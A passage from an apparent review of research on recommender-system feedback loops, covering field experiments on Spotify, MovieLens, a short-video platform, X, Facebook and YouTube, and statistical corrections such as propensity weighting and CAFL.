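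Whichever result the extension put on top got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all the orders they tested are close to performatively stable, at least for an engine that ranks by average clicks without personalising. Such an engine would keep whatever order it started with, as in the two-video example. Google's usual first result still got more clicks in the top place than other results did when the extension put them there, so Google's own order was not arbitrary.

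The experiment covers only the step from exposure to behaviour, because clicks from 85 people are far too few to alter Google's ranking model. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally or by email, so they may not be typical users, but the European Commission's case file reports a similar loss for a two-place drop among British users.

### A podcast shelf on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger trial of how personalisation affects the variety of people's listening. For two weeks in April and May 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening. Each person in the control group saw the ten podcasts most popular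 with people of the same gender, age band and country.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per person by 29%, almost entirely because more people tried a podcast at all. To measure individual diversity, the team used the Shannon entropy of each person's listening,

$$-\sum_{c} s_c \ln s_c ,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of the person's streams in category $c$, such as comedy or true crime. The entropy is 0 for someone who listens to a single category and 0.69 for someone who divides their listening equally between two. Among people who streamed something, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. At the same time, people's mixes of categories differed more from one another, by about 6% on the team's measure.

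The personalised shelf had attracted 36% more listeners, so the people who streamed in the two groups were not quite comparable. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have tried a podcast with either shelf, and found that diversity fell among them too. But entropy, the measure of diversity, also depends on how many categories a podcast's makers tag it with. A person who plays one podcast with four tags has an entropy of 1.39, twice that of a person who plays a comedy podcast and a true-crime podcast with one tag each. The team could not tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

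This is the reverse of the diversity paradox in the shopping simulations, where recommendations made each person's consumption more even but concentrated total demand. Much of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. Spotify's control users also got recommendations, and everyone in the same demographic group got the same ten recommendations, so almost any personalised list would make people differ more. The simulations compared people who followed recommendations with people who chose for themselves.

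In a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), recommendations reduced the diversity of total sales and left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ partly because they counted categories, whereas earlier research counted products. But their appendix also reports the count by product, and total listening was more evenly spread with personalisation by that measure too. The Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts was 0.642 with personalisation and 0.692 without. Counting categories instead of products therefore does not explain why the two experiments disagree about total demand.

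The treatment group also streamed 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the trial had not changed, and individual diversity there was about 3% lower. After the trial ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. This counts against the idea that two weeks of personalised suggestions permanently change what people look for, although only the first few weeks after the trial are a clean comparison, because Spotify gave the personalised shelf to all users in late May.

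Spotify calculated both sets of recommendations before the trial and did not update them while it ran. The shelf also disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The trial therefore measured the effect of a fixed list, with no feedback from people's responses to later recommendations.

Longer records from the same company fit the trial's result on individual diversity. According to Holtz and colleagues, an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and coauthors (2020) found that people listened to a wider variety when they chose for themselves than when the algorithm chose. People whose listening became more varied over time had moved away from algorithmic recommendations. They may have done so because their tastes were already broadening, so this doesn't establish that the algorithm had been limiting the variety of their listening.

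### Film ratings over many years

*Exploring The Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) is the classic study of an ongoing feedback loop. It used records from the film-recommendation site MovieLens, and these covered 17 years, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Chaney and colleagues suspect that MovieLens data favours collaborative filtering.

Nguyen (2014) explains the method in a blog post. The team left out each person's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, when people often rate films they saw before joining, and divided the rest into blocks of ten ratings. They then compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any. They judged how similar two films were using detailed tags describing the films' content.

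Over time, the films that MovieLens recommended to a person became slightly more alike, and so did the films the person rated. But people who followed the recommendations narrowed their range less than people who ignored them, and they gave their films higher ratings. Nguyen took this to mean that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that a recommender can slow it.

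People chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, which weakens this conclusion. Someone who joins the site to work through every samurai film has little use for its general suggestions, and the films they rate will become less varied no matter what the site recommends. A group of such people would make following recommendations look beneficial even if it had no effect. The recommender was also learning from everyone's ratings throughout, so the loop was running, but the study did not compare it with a model that had stopped learning.

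*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) later reproduced the pattern in a simulation. Each simulated user consumes increasingly similar items even without recommendations. Recommendations reduce this narrowing but make users more like one another. The MovieLens comparison looked only at variety within each person's history, so it could not have detected users becoming more alike.

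Other long-term records are less reassuring. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a later study that also separated followers from ignorers and found that followers' clicks formed increasingly tight clusters. It also cites 21 months of data from the online grocer LeShop, where shoppers spent more and more on recommended items. A self-reinforcing loop would increase the share of purchases that were recommended, but so would better recommendations or shoppers' growing trust in them. Sales figures alone cannot separate these explanations.

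### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that kept tracking people while the platform's model learned. The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The average user gets about 400 videos a day in their feed and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

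The platform had recruited 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, to record friendly clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and it ended for each user once one had appeared. Everyone else had the normal ranking. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them for eight weeks after the campaign.

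The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Reminders appeared in the feeds of only 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group, so these averages include many people who never saw one. If the whole effect came from the people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by about 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

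Late-night use was still higher in the treatment group after the bonus ended, by 6.9% in the first week and 3.6% in the eighth. Total use stayed between 0.8% and 1% higher for six weeks, though these differences were only just distinguishable from chance, and then the gap faded.

The margins of error for the campaign-week figures are too narrow. They match those of 1.6 million independent observations, but the data come from 200,000 people over eight days, and one person's days resemble each other. The week-by-week analysis avoids this problem by counting each person once. It gives similar effects for the campaign week, 13.8% for late-night use and 2.1% for total use, both clearly above zero.

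Two further comparisons suggest the bonus worked as designed. Among people who did not open the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, the groups saw equally few reminders and used the app the same amount. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to a mistake in the model that ordinary feedback could not correct. Suppose the platform underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos. It shows few of them, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. If changing the recommendations also has a cost, the platform will ignore small amounts of evidence and keep its current policy. The range of evidence it ignores is called the inaction zone.

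In their mathematical model, $\theta$ is the person's true taste for celebrity videos on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m_0$ is the platform's current estimate. New evidence gets a weight $\omega$, which is larger when the evidence is more informative. On average, the evidence moves the estimate from $m_0$ to $(1-\omega)m_0+\omega\theta$. The platform changes its recommendations only if this revision is larger than some threshold $\Delta$:

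$$\omega\,|\theta-m_0|>\Delta .$$

For example, a viewer's true taste might be 0.6, while the platform estimates it at 0.2 and ignores revisions smaller than 0.1. If ordinary viewing gives the new evidence a weight of 0.1, the revision is 0.04 and nothing changes. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the revision is 0.2 and the platform acts on an estimate of 0.4, which is still too low but has half the original error.

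Luo and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the platform's software to contain a literal threshold, and they don't claim that it does. Without one, the estimate would still improve only slowly, because the platform would rarely show the videos that could correct it. They call the campaign "forced exploration" because it made the system show people something its own ranking had rejected.

### Did the algorithm learn from the campaign?

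Luo and colleagues could not inspect the model, so they inferred the update from changes in people's feeds. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, anime 2.5%, sports 1.3% and celebrity entertainment 0.6%. Books lost 2.4% of their share and cars 1.8%. These changes are relative, and they are small in absolute terms. Games went from about 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%.

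The categories that gained the most from the campaign were those that had appeared most often, before the experiment, in the feeds of people with a strong interest in celebrities. This is what would happen if the model had raised its estimate of how closely the treated users resembled celebrity fans.

Several other explanations fit less well. If the clips had attracted people only as a novelty, the extra viewing should have centred on the clips and faded when they disappeared. The clips might also have worked as advertising, increasing viewers' appetite for celebrities and related entertainment. To test this, Luo and colleagues calculated the share of recommended videos in each category that people played. If appetite had changed, this share should have risen most in categories related to celebrities, but it rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content ($p=0.23$).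 They take the general rise as a sign that the model had become better at choosing videos within each category. They accept that the clips may instead have made people fonder of the platform as a whole, although this is less likely because live viewing did not increase.

They also argue that one clip among 400 videos a day is too little advertising to have such broad and lasting effects. But one clip is also very little training data. For the model to have learned so much from it, the first response must have led to more related videos, and responses to those must have led to still more. That would be a full feedback loop, but the team did not trace it step by step.

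A change of habit could explain much of the same evidence without any learning by the model. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account. If it recommends more gaming videos at 3 a.m. than at noon, people who start staying up later will see a larger share of them over the whole day, even if the model's estimate of their interests has not changed. If a week of late nights shifts people's bedtimes for weeks, the change in their feeds will last as long. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it should repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed, but a habit of watching later could do both. The category that gained most was games, well ahead of celebrity entertainment, which counts slightly against the idea that the model had discovered a taste for celebrities. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the day would help separate the explanations.

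The team's evidence on who responded most is weaker. Their theory predicts the largest changes for people who previously saw a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the model has some evidence of their interest but its estimate is still uncertain. The share of celebrity videos rose most for two such groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, and hardly changed for the people who had seen the most. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and they were measured in the campaign week, when the bonus was still in force.

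The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a small, brief change to a feed can alter people's use of a platform for weeks, but weaker evidence that retraining was the reason. Including a group that saw the reminders but had a model that ignored their responses would have shown whether retraining was the reason, because any lasting effect in that group must have come from the people themselves.

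Sharing one model between the treatment and control groups creates another problem, which also affects ordinary platform trials. The model trains on everyone's responses, so some of what it learned from the treatment group may have changed the control group's feeds, which would make the measured difference too small. Luo and colleagues expect this leakage to be limited, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and a person's own history has the most influence on their feed. It would matter more in a trial that treated half of users, since more of the training data would come from people who had seen the change.

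### When the loop corrects an error

If Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism, the loop made the model more accurate. One unusual recommendation produced evidence against the model's existing estimate, and retraining moved that estimate towards what people were willing to watch. In the models of runaway taste, by contrast, a recommender strengthens whatever estimate it already has.

The same correction would explain why people stayed up. The model learned what they would watch at 3 a.m., although the campaign's designers had not wanted to encourage late-night viewing. Some people may have taken the advice. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant. Luo and colleagues measured time on the app, not sleep or satisfaction, so the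 experiment does not show whether the people who stayed up were glad of the better recommendations the next morning.

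## Do personalised feeds cut people off from opposing views?

The bedtime clips reached most of their viewers because the campaign gave them a bonus in the ranking. Eli Pariser feared that political views a person doesn't share would get no such bonus and would slowly drop out of their feed. Researchers can use records of what people see to check whether a personalised feed contains less content from the other political side than an unpersonalised one. To find out whether that difference changes people's opinions, they have to alter people's feeds and then question them.

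Such experiments test for ideological polarisation, in which people's positions on issues move further apart, and affective polarisation, in which people come to dislike the other party and its supporters more.

### How much of the other side do people see?

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) analysed what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. They used Facebook's estimate of each user's political leaning to classify friends, pages and groups. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. The rest came from sources that did not clearly lean either way. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

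Facebook feeds therefore leaned towards one side, but few excluded opposing views entirely. These figures don't show how much the ranking contributed to the imbalance, because the friends and pages people choose also affect what they see.

X allows a better comparison because it offers two feeds. The "Following" feed was chronological in 2023 and contained only posts from accounts the user followed, while the "For You" feed adds other accounts and ranks everything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred people. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, so the algorithm showed them more of the other side than the accounts they followed did. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share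 rose slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Among posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured the user's own side in both groups.

The loop can also show people more opposing views, the reverse of a filter bubble. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024 and asked them about their values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the results. People followed accounts that reflected their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, yet they appeared to influence the algorithm more than likes did. People often reply to posts that anger them, so arguing with an opponent brings more posts from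 opponents into the feed.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the software's reply predictions had been the largest source of such posts. He said X reduced these posts roughly tenfold in July 2026 by giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight.

People may also see plenty about the other side, but in posts that are hostile to it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other party. A feed full of such posts could increase affective polarisation even though it isn't a filter bubble in the sense of leaving the other side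 out.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the main experiment on how X's ranking affects opinions, in the summer of 2023. They worked without X's cooperation and recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

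The team could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. None of the effects of turning the algorithm off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
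|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shifts were modest but visible in the raw answers. For example, 40.9% of those who turned the algorithm on had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who kept the chronological feed.

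Opinions moved towards the right, and the two parties' supporters did not come to dislike each other more. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a filter bubble, in which each side becomes more extreme. A slant in the content is a simpler explanation. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change in opinions, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

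If the effect were reversible, turning the algorithm off should have changed the combined attitudes by about −0.12. The estimated change was +0.02, and it came from the larger of the two groups, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Why a follow outlasts the feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among those who turned the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Those who turned it on also followed more political activists, and all of the increase came from conservative activists. People who turned the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as those who left it on.

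New follows change the chronological feed as well. The team checked what people would have seen there at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had turned the algorithm on. A few follows can have a large effect because accounts that post more take up more of a chronological feed. If someone who follows 50 accounts that each post once a day adds two activists who each post 25 times a day, half of the posts in their feed will come from those two.

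A follow can preserve the effect of a recommendation outside both the model and the person. In the models of changing taste, an interest can fade once the system stops reinforcing it, but a follow stays in place until someone removes it, so the posts keep arriving even if the interest has faded. The "For You" feed also draws on the list of followed accounts, so one recommended post that leads to a follow can change what both feeds show months later, without any retraining.

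The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the claim that its effects persist relies on comparing two groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. The feed comparison also depends on the 599 people who ran the team's browser extension at the end.

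To test this directly, researchers would give people the algorithmic feed for several weeks and then return everyone to the chronological one. They would also restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half. If opinions returned to normal only in that half, the changes to people's follow lists must have been sustaining the effect.

### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the best-known experiments of this kind took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and on Facebook less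 uncivil content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. From 24 September to 23 December, they moved all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of half of a sample of 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the content that replaced them came from sources with no clear leaning. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a third experiment, which reduced reshared posts, also left political attitudes unchanged.

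These results conflict less with the X experiment than they first appear to. Guess and colleagues turned an algorithm off, which had no political effect on X either. Nyhan and colleagues could have missed effects on Facebook as small as those found on X. They could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the significant effects on opinions in the X experiment were between 0.08 and 0.12. This comparison is rough because the two teams mostly measured different attitudes. Both measured affective polarisation, which changed in neither experiment.

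Nyhan and colleagues also found that people engaged with a higher proportion of the like-minded posts that still reached them. A ranking system that could adjust to this would probably register it as growing interest and show more such posts. The experiment kept these posts demoted for three months, so it measured the effects of showing fewer of them while preventing the feedback loop from restoring the old feed.

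The default feed was also unusual during part of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For some weeks, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing a chronological feed with a restrained algorithm that may differ from the one people normally use, and they did not account for this.

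### Half a video on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, on a copy of YouTube's interface that the researchers built. In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, one at a time, each from a list of four recommendations. A balanced system recommended two videos from each side, while a slanted one recommended three from the same side as the last video watched and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

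The team measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons between the two systems showed no significant effect. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

The slanted system was a weak treatment, though. Its recommendations depended on the last video watched, so anyone who picked the one opposing video then got three more from that side. For a person choosing at random, the chance that each of the four choices agrees with the first video is 75%, 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is about 62%, only 12 percentage points above the balanced system's 50%, or about half a video over four choices. In practice, the system raised the like-minded share by 12 points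 among conservatives (about half a video) and 6 points among liberals (about a quarter of a video). It would be surprising if such a small change in viewing had a large effect on opinions about gun control.

The fourth experiment tested a stronger treatment in which participants could not choose what to watch. It showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, as in the popular idea of a "rabbit hole". The increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Whether the series was liberal or conservative did affect moderates' opinions, so the survey could detect persuasion.

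The participants' choices did not train a model, and the recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history. The experiments therefore tested how a given set of recommendations affects opinions, but not how a feed changes as it learns from one person.

### What YouTube does with a partisan history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the real, personalised recommender but replaced the viewers with automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched far-right channels, from a panel of American internet users. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The others followed recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always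 playing the first video in the sidebar.

Viewing was less partisan for the bots that followed recommendations than for the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. This is consistent with earlier tests in which YouTube recommended partisan videos to partisan accounts, because recommendations can be partisan but still less so than what the person would otherwise have watched.

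In a second experiment, bots with a history of watching far-right videos switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos, whether the history contained 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history. YouTube's sidebar therefore depended mainly on recent viewing, unlike a list of followed accounts on X, which stays in place until the user changes it.

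Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret the gap between the bots as a measure of the person's own preference, but two features of the design probably make this estimate too high. They classified people by all 120 videos, including the last 60, which only the copying bot watched. Someone whose viewing happened to become more partisan halfway through was therefore more likely to count as a heavy far-right viewer. The real people had also used YouTube for years before choosing these videos, so their "preference" may include the effects of earlier recommendations.

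The bots also had no preferences and always played the first video in the list. A person who picked the most partisan video from every list would give the recommender different data and might get quite different recommendations.

### Removing hostility instead of disagreement

One experiment did change affective polarisation, by selecting posts based on their hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted their "For You" feeds, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered those of the treatment groups for a week.

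The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. This group then rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than its control group did, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. For another group, the extension added hostile posts that matched each person's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%. That group's ratings were 2.5 degrees colder than its control group's. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of about 2 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study does not show how long the effects lasted.

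The contrast with Facebook suggests that the tone of political content matters more than which side it comes from. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues demoted all content from like-minded sources, and most of that content was not political. Piccardi and colleagues targeted about a tenth of what people saw on X, chosen for its hostility.

Whether an engagement-based ranking would undo such a change depends on how people respond to the hostile posts. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Even a small drop in engagement could matter, because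 a model trained on engagement would learn from it each time it was retrained.

### What the null results leave open

Together, the null results are good evidence against the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary users. They are much weaker evidence about slow effects, because the treatments lasted between 23 minutes and three months, whereas many people have used ranked feeds for over a decade. Liu and colleagues accept that their experiments can't rule out effects from years of exposure, or large effects on a small group of susceptible people.

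When Guess and colleagues turned off the ranking, participants still had the friends, groups and habits they had acquired while using it. If the ranking had already changed their opinions, three months without it might not change them back. An experiment on people opening their first account would avoid this problem. The X users who turned the algorithm on are closer to new users than the Facebook sample is, though many had probably used the algorithmic feed before.

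These experiments also change the feeds of only a few thousand people, while millions of others keep theirs. A participant's friends still see the usual feed, argue about it and post in response to it, so the experiments mostly miss the influence between friends that the opinion models describe.

### Ranking also changes what people post

Ranking also affects what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, and people learn from this which messages spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people who use a chronological feed. The political scientist Kevin Munger had made a similar argument about the Facebook experiments in a blog post, suggesting that the audience's effect on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

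An ordinary experiment cannot detect this, however large it is. Suppose the total effect on a person's opinion is

$$d\,r + s\,R,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the person has a ranked feed and 0 if not, and $R$ is the share of all users who have one. The number $d$ is the direct effect of seeing a ranked feed, and $s$ is the effect of living with the posts that people write for ranked feeds. An experiment on a few thousand users barely changes $R$, so $sR$ is the same in both groups and the difference between them is $d$. If the whole platform abandoned ranking, opinions would eventually change by $d+s$. With $d=0.02$ and $s=0.10$, a perfect experiment would find an effect of 0.02 when the total is 0.12.

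Those numbers are invented, and $s$ could be close to zero. Clementson's argument explains how weak effects on individual readers could coexist with serious harm to public debate, but it doesn't show that the harm exists. The growing incivility of American politicians online fits the argument, though audiences can reward incivility with attention even without a ranking algorithm. To measure $s$, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire communities, such as all users of one language, and compare what their members write.

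### Sorting without a recommender

People also narrow their own exposure. In the YouTube experiments, participants with liberal or conservative views chose like-minded videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random, under both the slanted and the balanced system. Liu and colleagues also cite research showing that many viewers reached political videos through links on other websites, and that viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. On X, Democrats saw the fewest conservative posts in the feed that showed only accounts they had chosen to follow.

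Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether a network would divide along party lines without a recommendation algorithm. They simulated a simple platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow one another. Three familiar patterns appeared: users mostly followed others from their own party, a small elite received most of the attention, and more partisan users gained more influence. They also tested six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed and an algorithm that favours posts with appeal across party lines. The improvements were modest, and some remedies eased one problem but worsened another.

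This simulation is evidence that a recommender isn't necessary for political sorting, but it still contains a feedback loop. Users repost what provokes a reaction, which makes the people who wrote those posts more visible and brings them followers who repost them again. A recommender trained on those reactions could speed up or slow down the process.

The simulated users are also a weakness. A language model trained on millions of partisan arguments may portray a Democrat or a Republican as a caricature who follows only allies and reposts only outrage. Real people also follow relatives, football clubs and the local weather service, and such non-political content made up most of what users saw on Facebook in 2020.

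## What can a platform do to weaken the loop?

A platform controls how its recommender learns and what it shows, though it can't stop people from choosing like-minded company. Engineers can adjust the training data to account for which items people had a chance to see. This has no direct downside for users, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. Engineers can also change the recommendations to collect that evidence, which usually means showing some people items they like less. Either way, they need a test that can detect the benefit, and the usual tests often fail to detect it.

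### Weighting clicks by the chance of being shown

An item's propensity is the probability that the system shows it to a given person. In propensity weighting, the engineer logs this probability with every recommendation and divides each response by it, so a click on an item the person was unlikely to be shown counts for more.

Suppose 1,000 people use a site. The system shows one item to a random 10% of them and gets 20 clicks, and shows another to a random 80% and gets 80 clicks. A model fitted to raw clicks would rate the second item four times as high. Weighting divides each item's clicks by the share of people who were shown it, which gives $20/0.1=200$ for the first item and $80/0.8=100$ for the second. These figures estimate the clicks each item would have received if everyone had seen it, and they rank the first item higher.

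The same weights correct the error that an engineer computes from a log. In the earlier notation, with $p_{ui}$ as the propensity of item $i$ for user $u$, the weighted error is

$$\hat{L}_{w}(f)=\frac{1}{|U|\,|I|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\frac{\delta(f(u,i),\,r^{o}_{ui})}{p_{ui}}.$$

A user-item pair with a propensity of 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of being logged and gets a weight of ten when it is, so on average it counts once. If the observed responses are accurate, the weighted error is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error over all users and items.

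The weighted estimates have high variance. In the example, suppose exactly 200 people would click on the first item if they saw it, and 100 on the second. The standard error is then about 42 clicks for the first item and 5 for the second, because so few people saw the first. At a propensity of one in a thousand, one accidental click counts as 1,000. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back some of the bias against rarely shown items.

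Weighting cannot work when the propensity is zero. On the two-video page, the system always put A first, so the log contains no clicks on B in the top position to weight. The method therefore needs a recommender that already orders videos partly at random.

A correction based on a record of what the system displayed accounts only for the system's choices, not for how likely each person was to leave a rating. Chen and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to rate randomly selected items, and these ratings were distributed differently from the ones people volunteered. People tend to rate what they like, and things they find especially good or bad.

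### A correction for repeated retraining

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) adapted the idea to systems that retrain many times. Its method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), relies on the fact that past responses affect the next recommendation only through the model's current estimates. The platform has those estimates, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was when it was made. CAFL uses these probabilities to weight the responses and estimate how people would have responded if the recommendations had not depended on their earlier behaviour.

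Many systems never recommend the same film to a person twice. After the first recommendation, the film's propensity drops to zero and ordinary weighting no longer works. CAFL instead uses the response from the round when the film could still be recommended.

In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation per round and never repeats it. Let $n$ be the number of possible user-item pairs. By round $t$, a response from round $s$, when the system chose that pair with probability $p$, has the weight

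$$w=\frac{1}{n-s}\left[(t-s)+\frac{n-t}{(n-s+1)\,p}\right],$$

scaled so that a purely random choice would get a weight of 1. With ten pairs and five rounds completed, a first-round response gets a weight of 0.56 if the system had a 50% chance of choosing that pair, and 3.2 if it had a 2% chance. Ordinary inverse weights on the same scale would be 0.2 and 5. The correction fades as the log fills up, and after ten rounds every response has a weight of 1, because the system has tried every pair and no selection is left to correct.

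The proof assumes that recommending an item to someone does not affect that person's ratings of other items, or anyone else's ratings, in the same round. It also assumes that every pairing of a person and an item had some chance of being recommended in at least one round, and that a person would respond to a recommendation in the same way at any time. Boredom and changing tastes violate this last assumption, although Krauth and colleagues suggest combining CAFL with a model in which tastes vary over time.

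The paper tests CAFL only in simulations. In one comparison, CAFL reduced the average squared error of predictions by 9% relative to an uncorrected model, while the best earlier correction reduced it by 5%. In most cases, a model trained on randomly chosen items still predicted better than CAFL, so CAFL's weights did not fully make up for the missing data.

CAFL made people's recommendations less alike in a simulation based on MovieLens ratings, but more alike in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation. In that second simulation, a model trained on random data also produced more similar recommendations than the uncorrected model, so the feedback had been making people less alike. This complicates the earlier finding that constant retraining makes people converge. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the loop.

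### Exploration on a live platform

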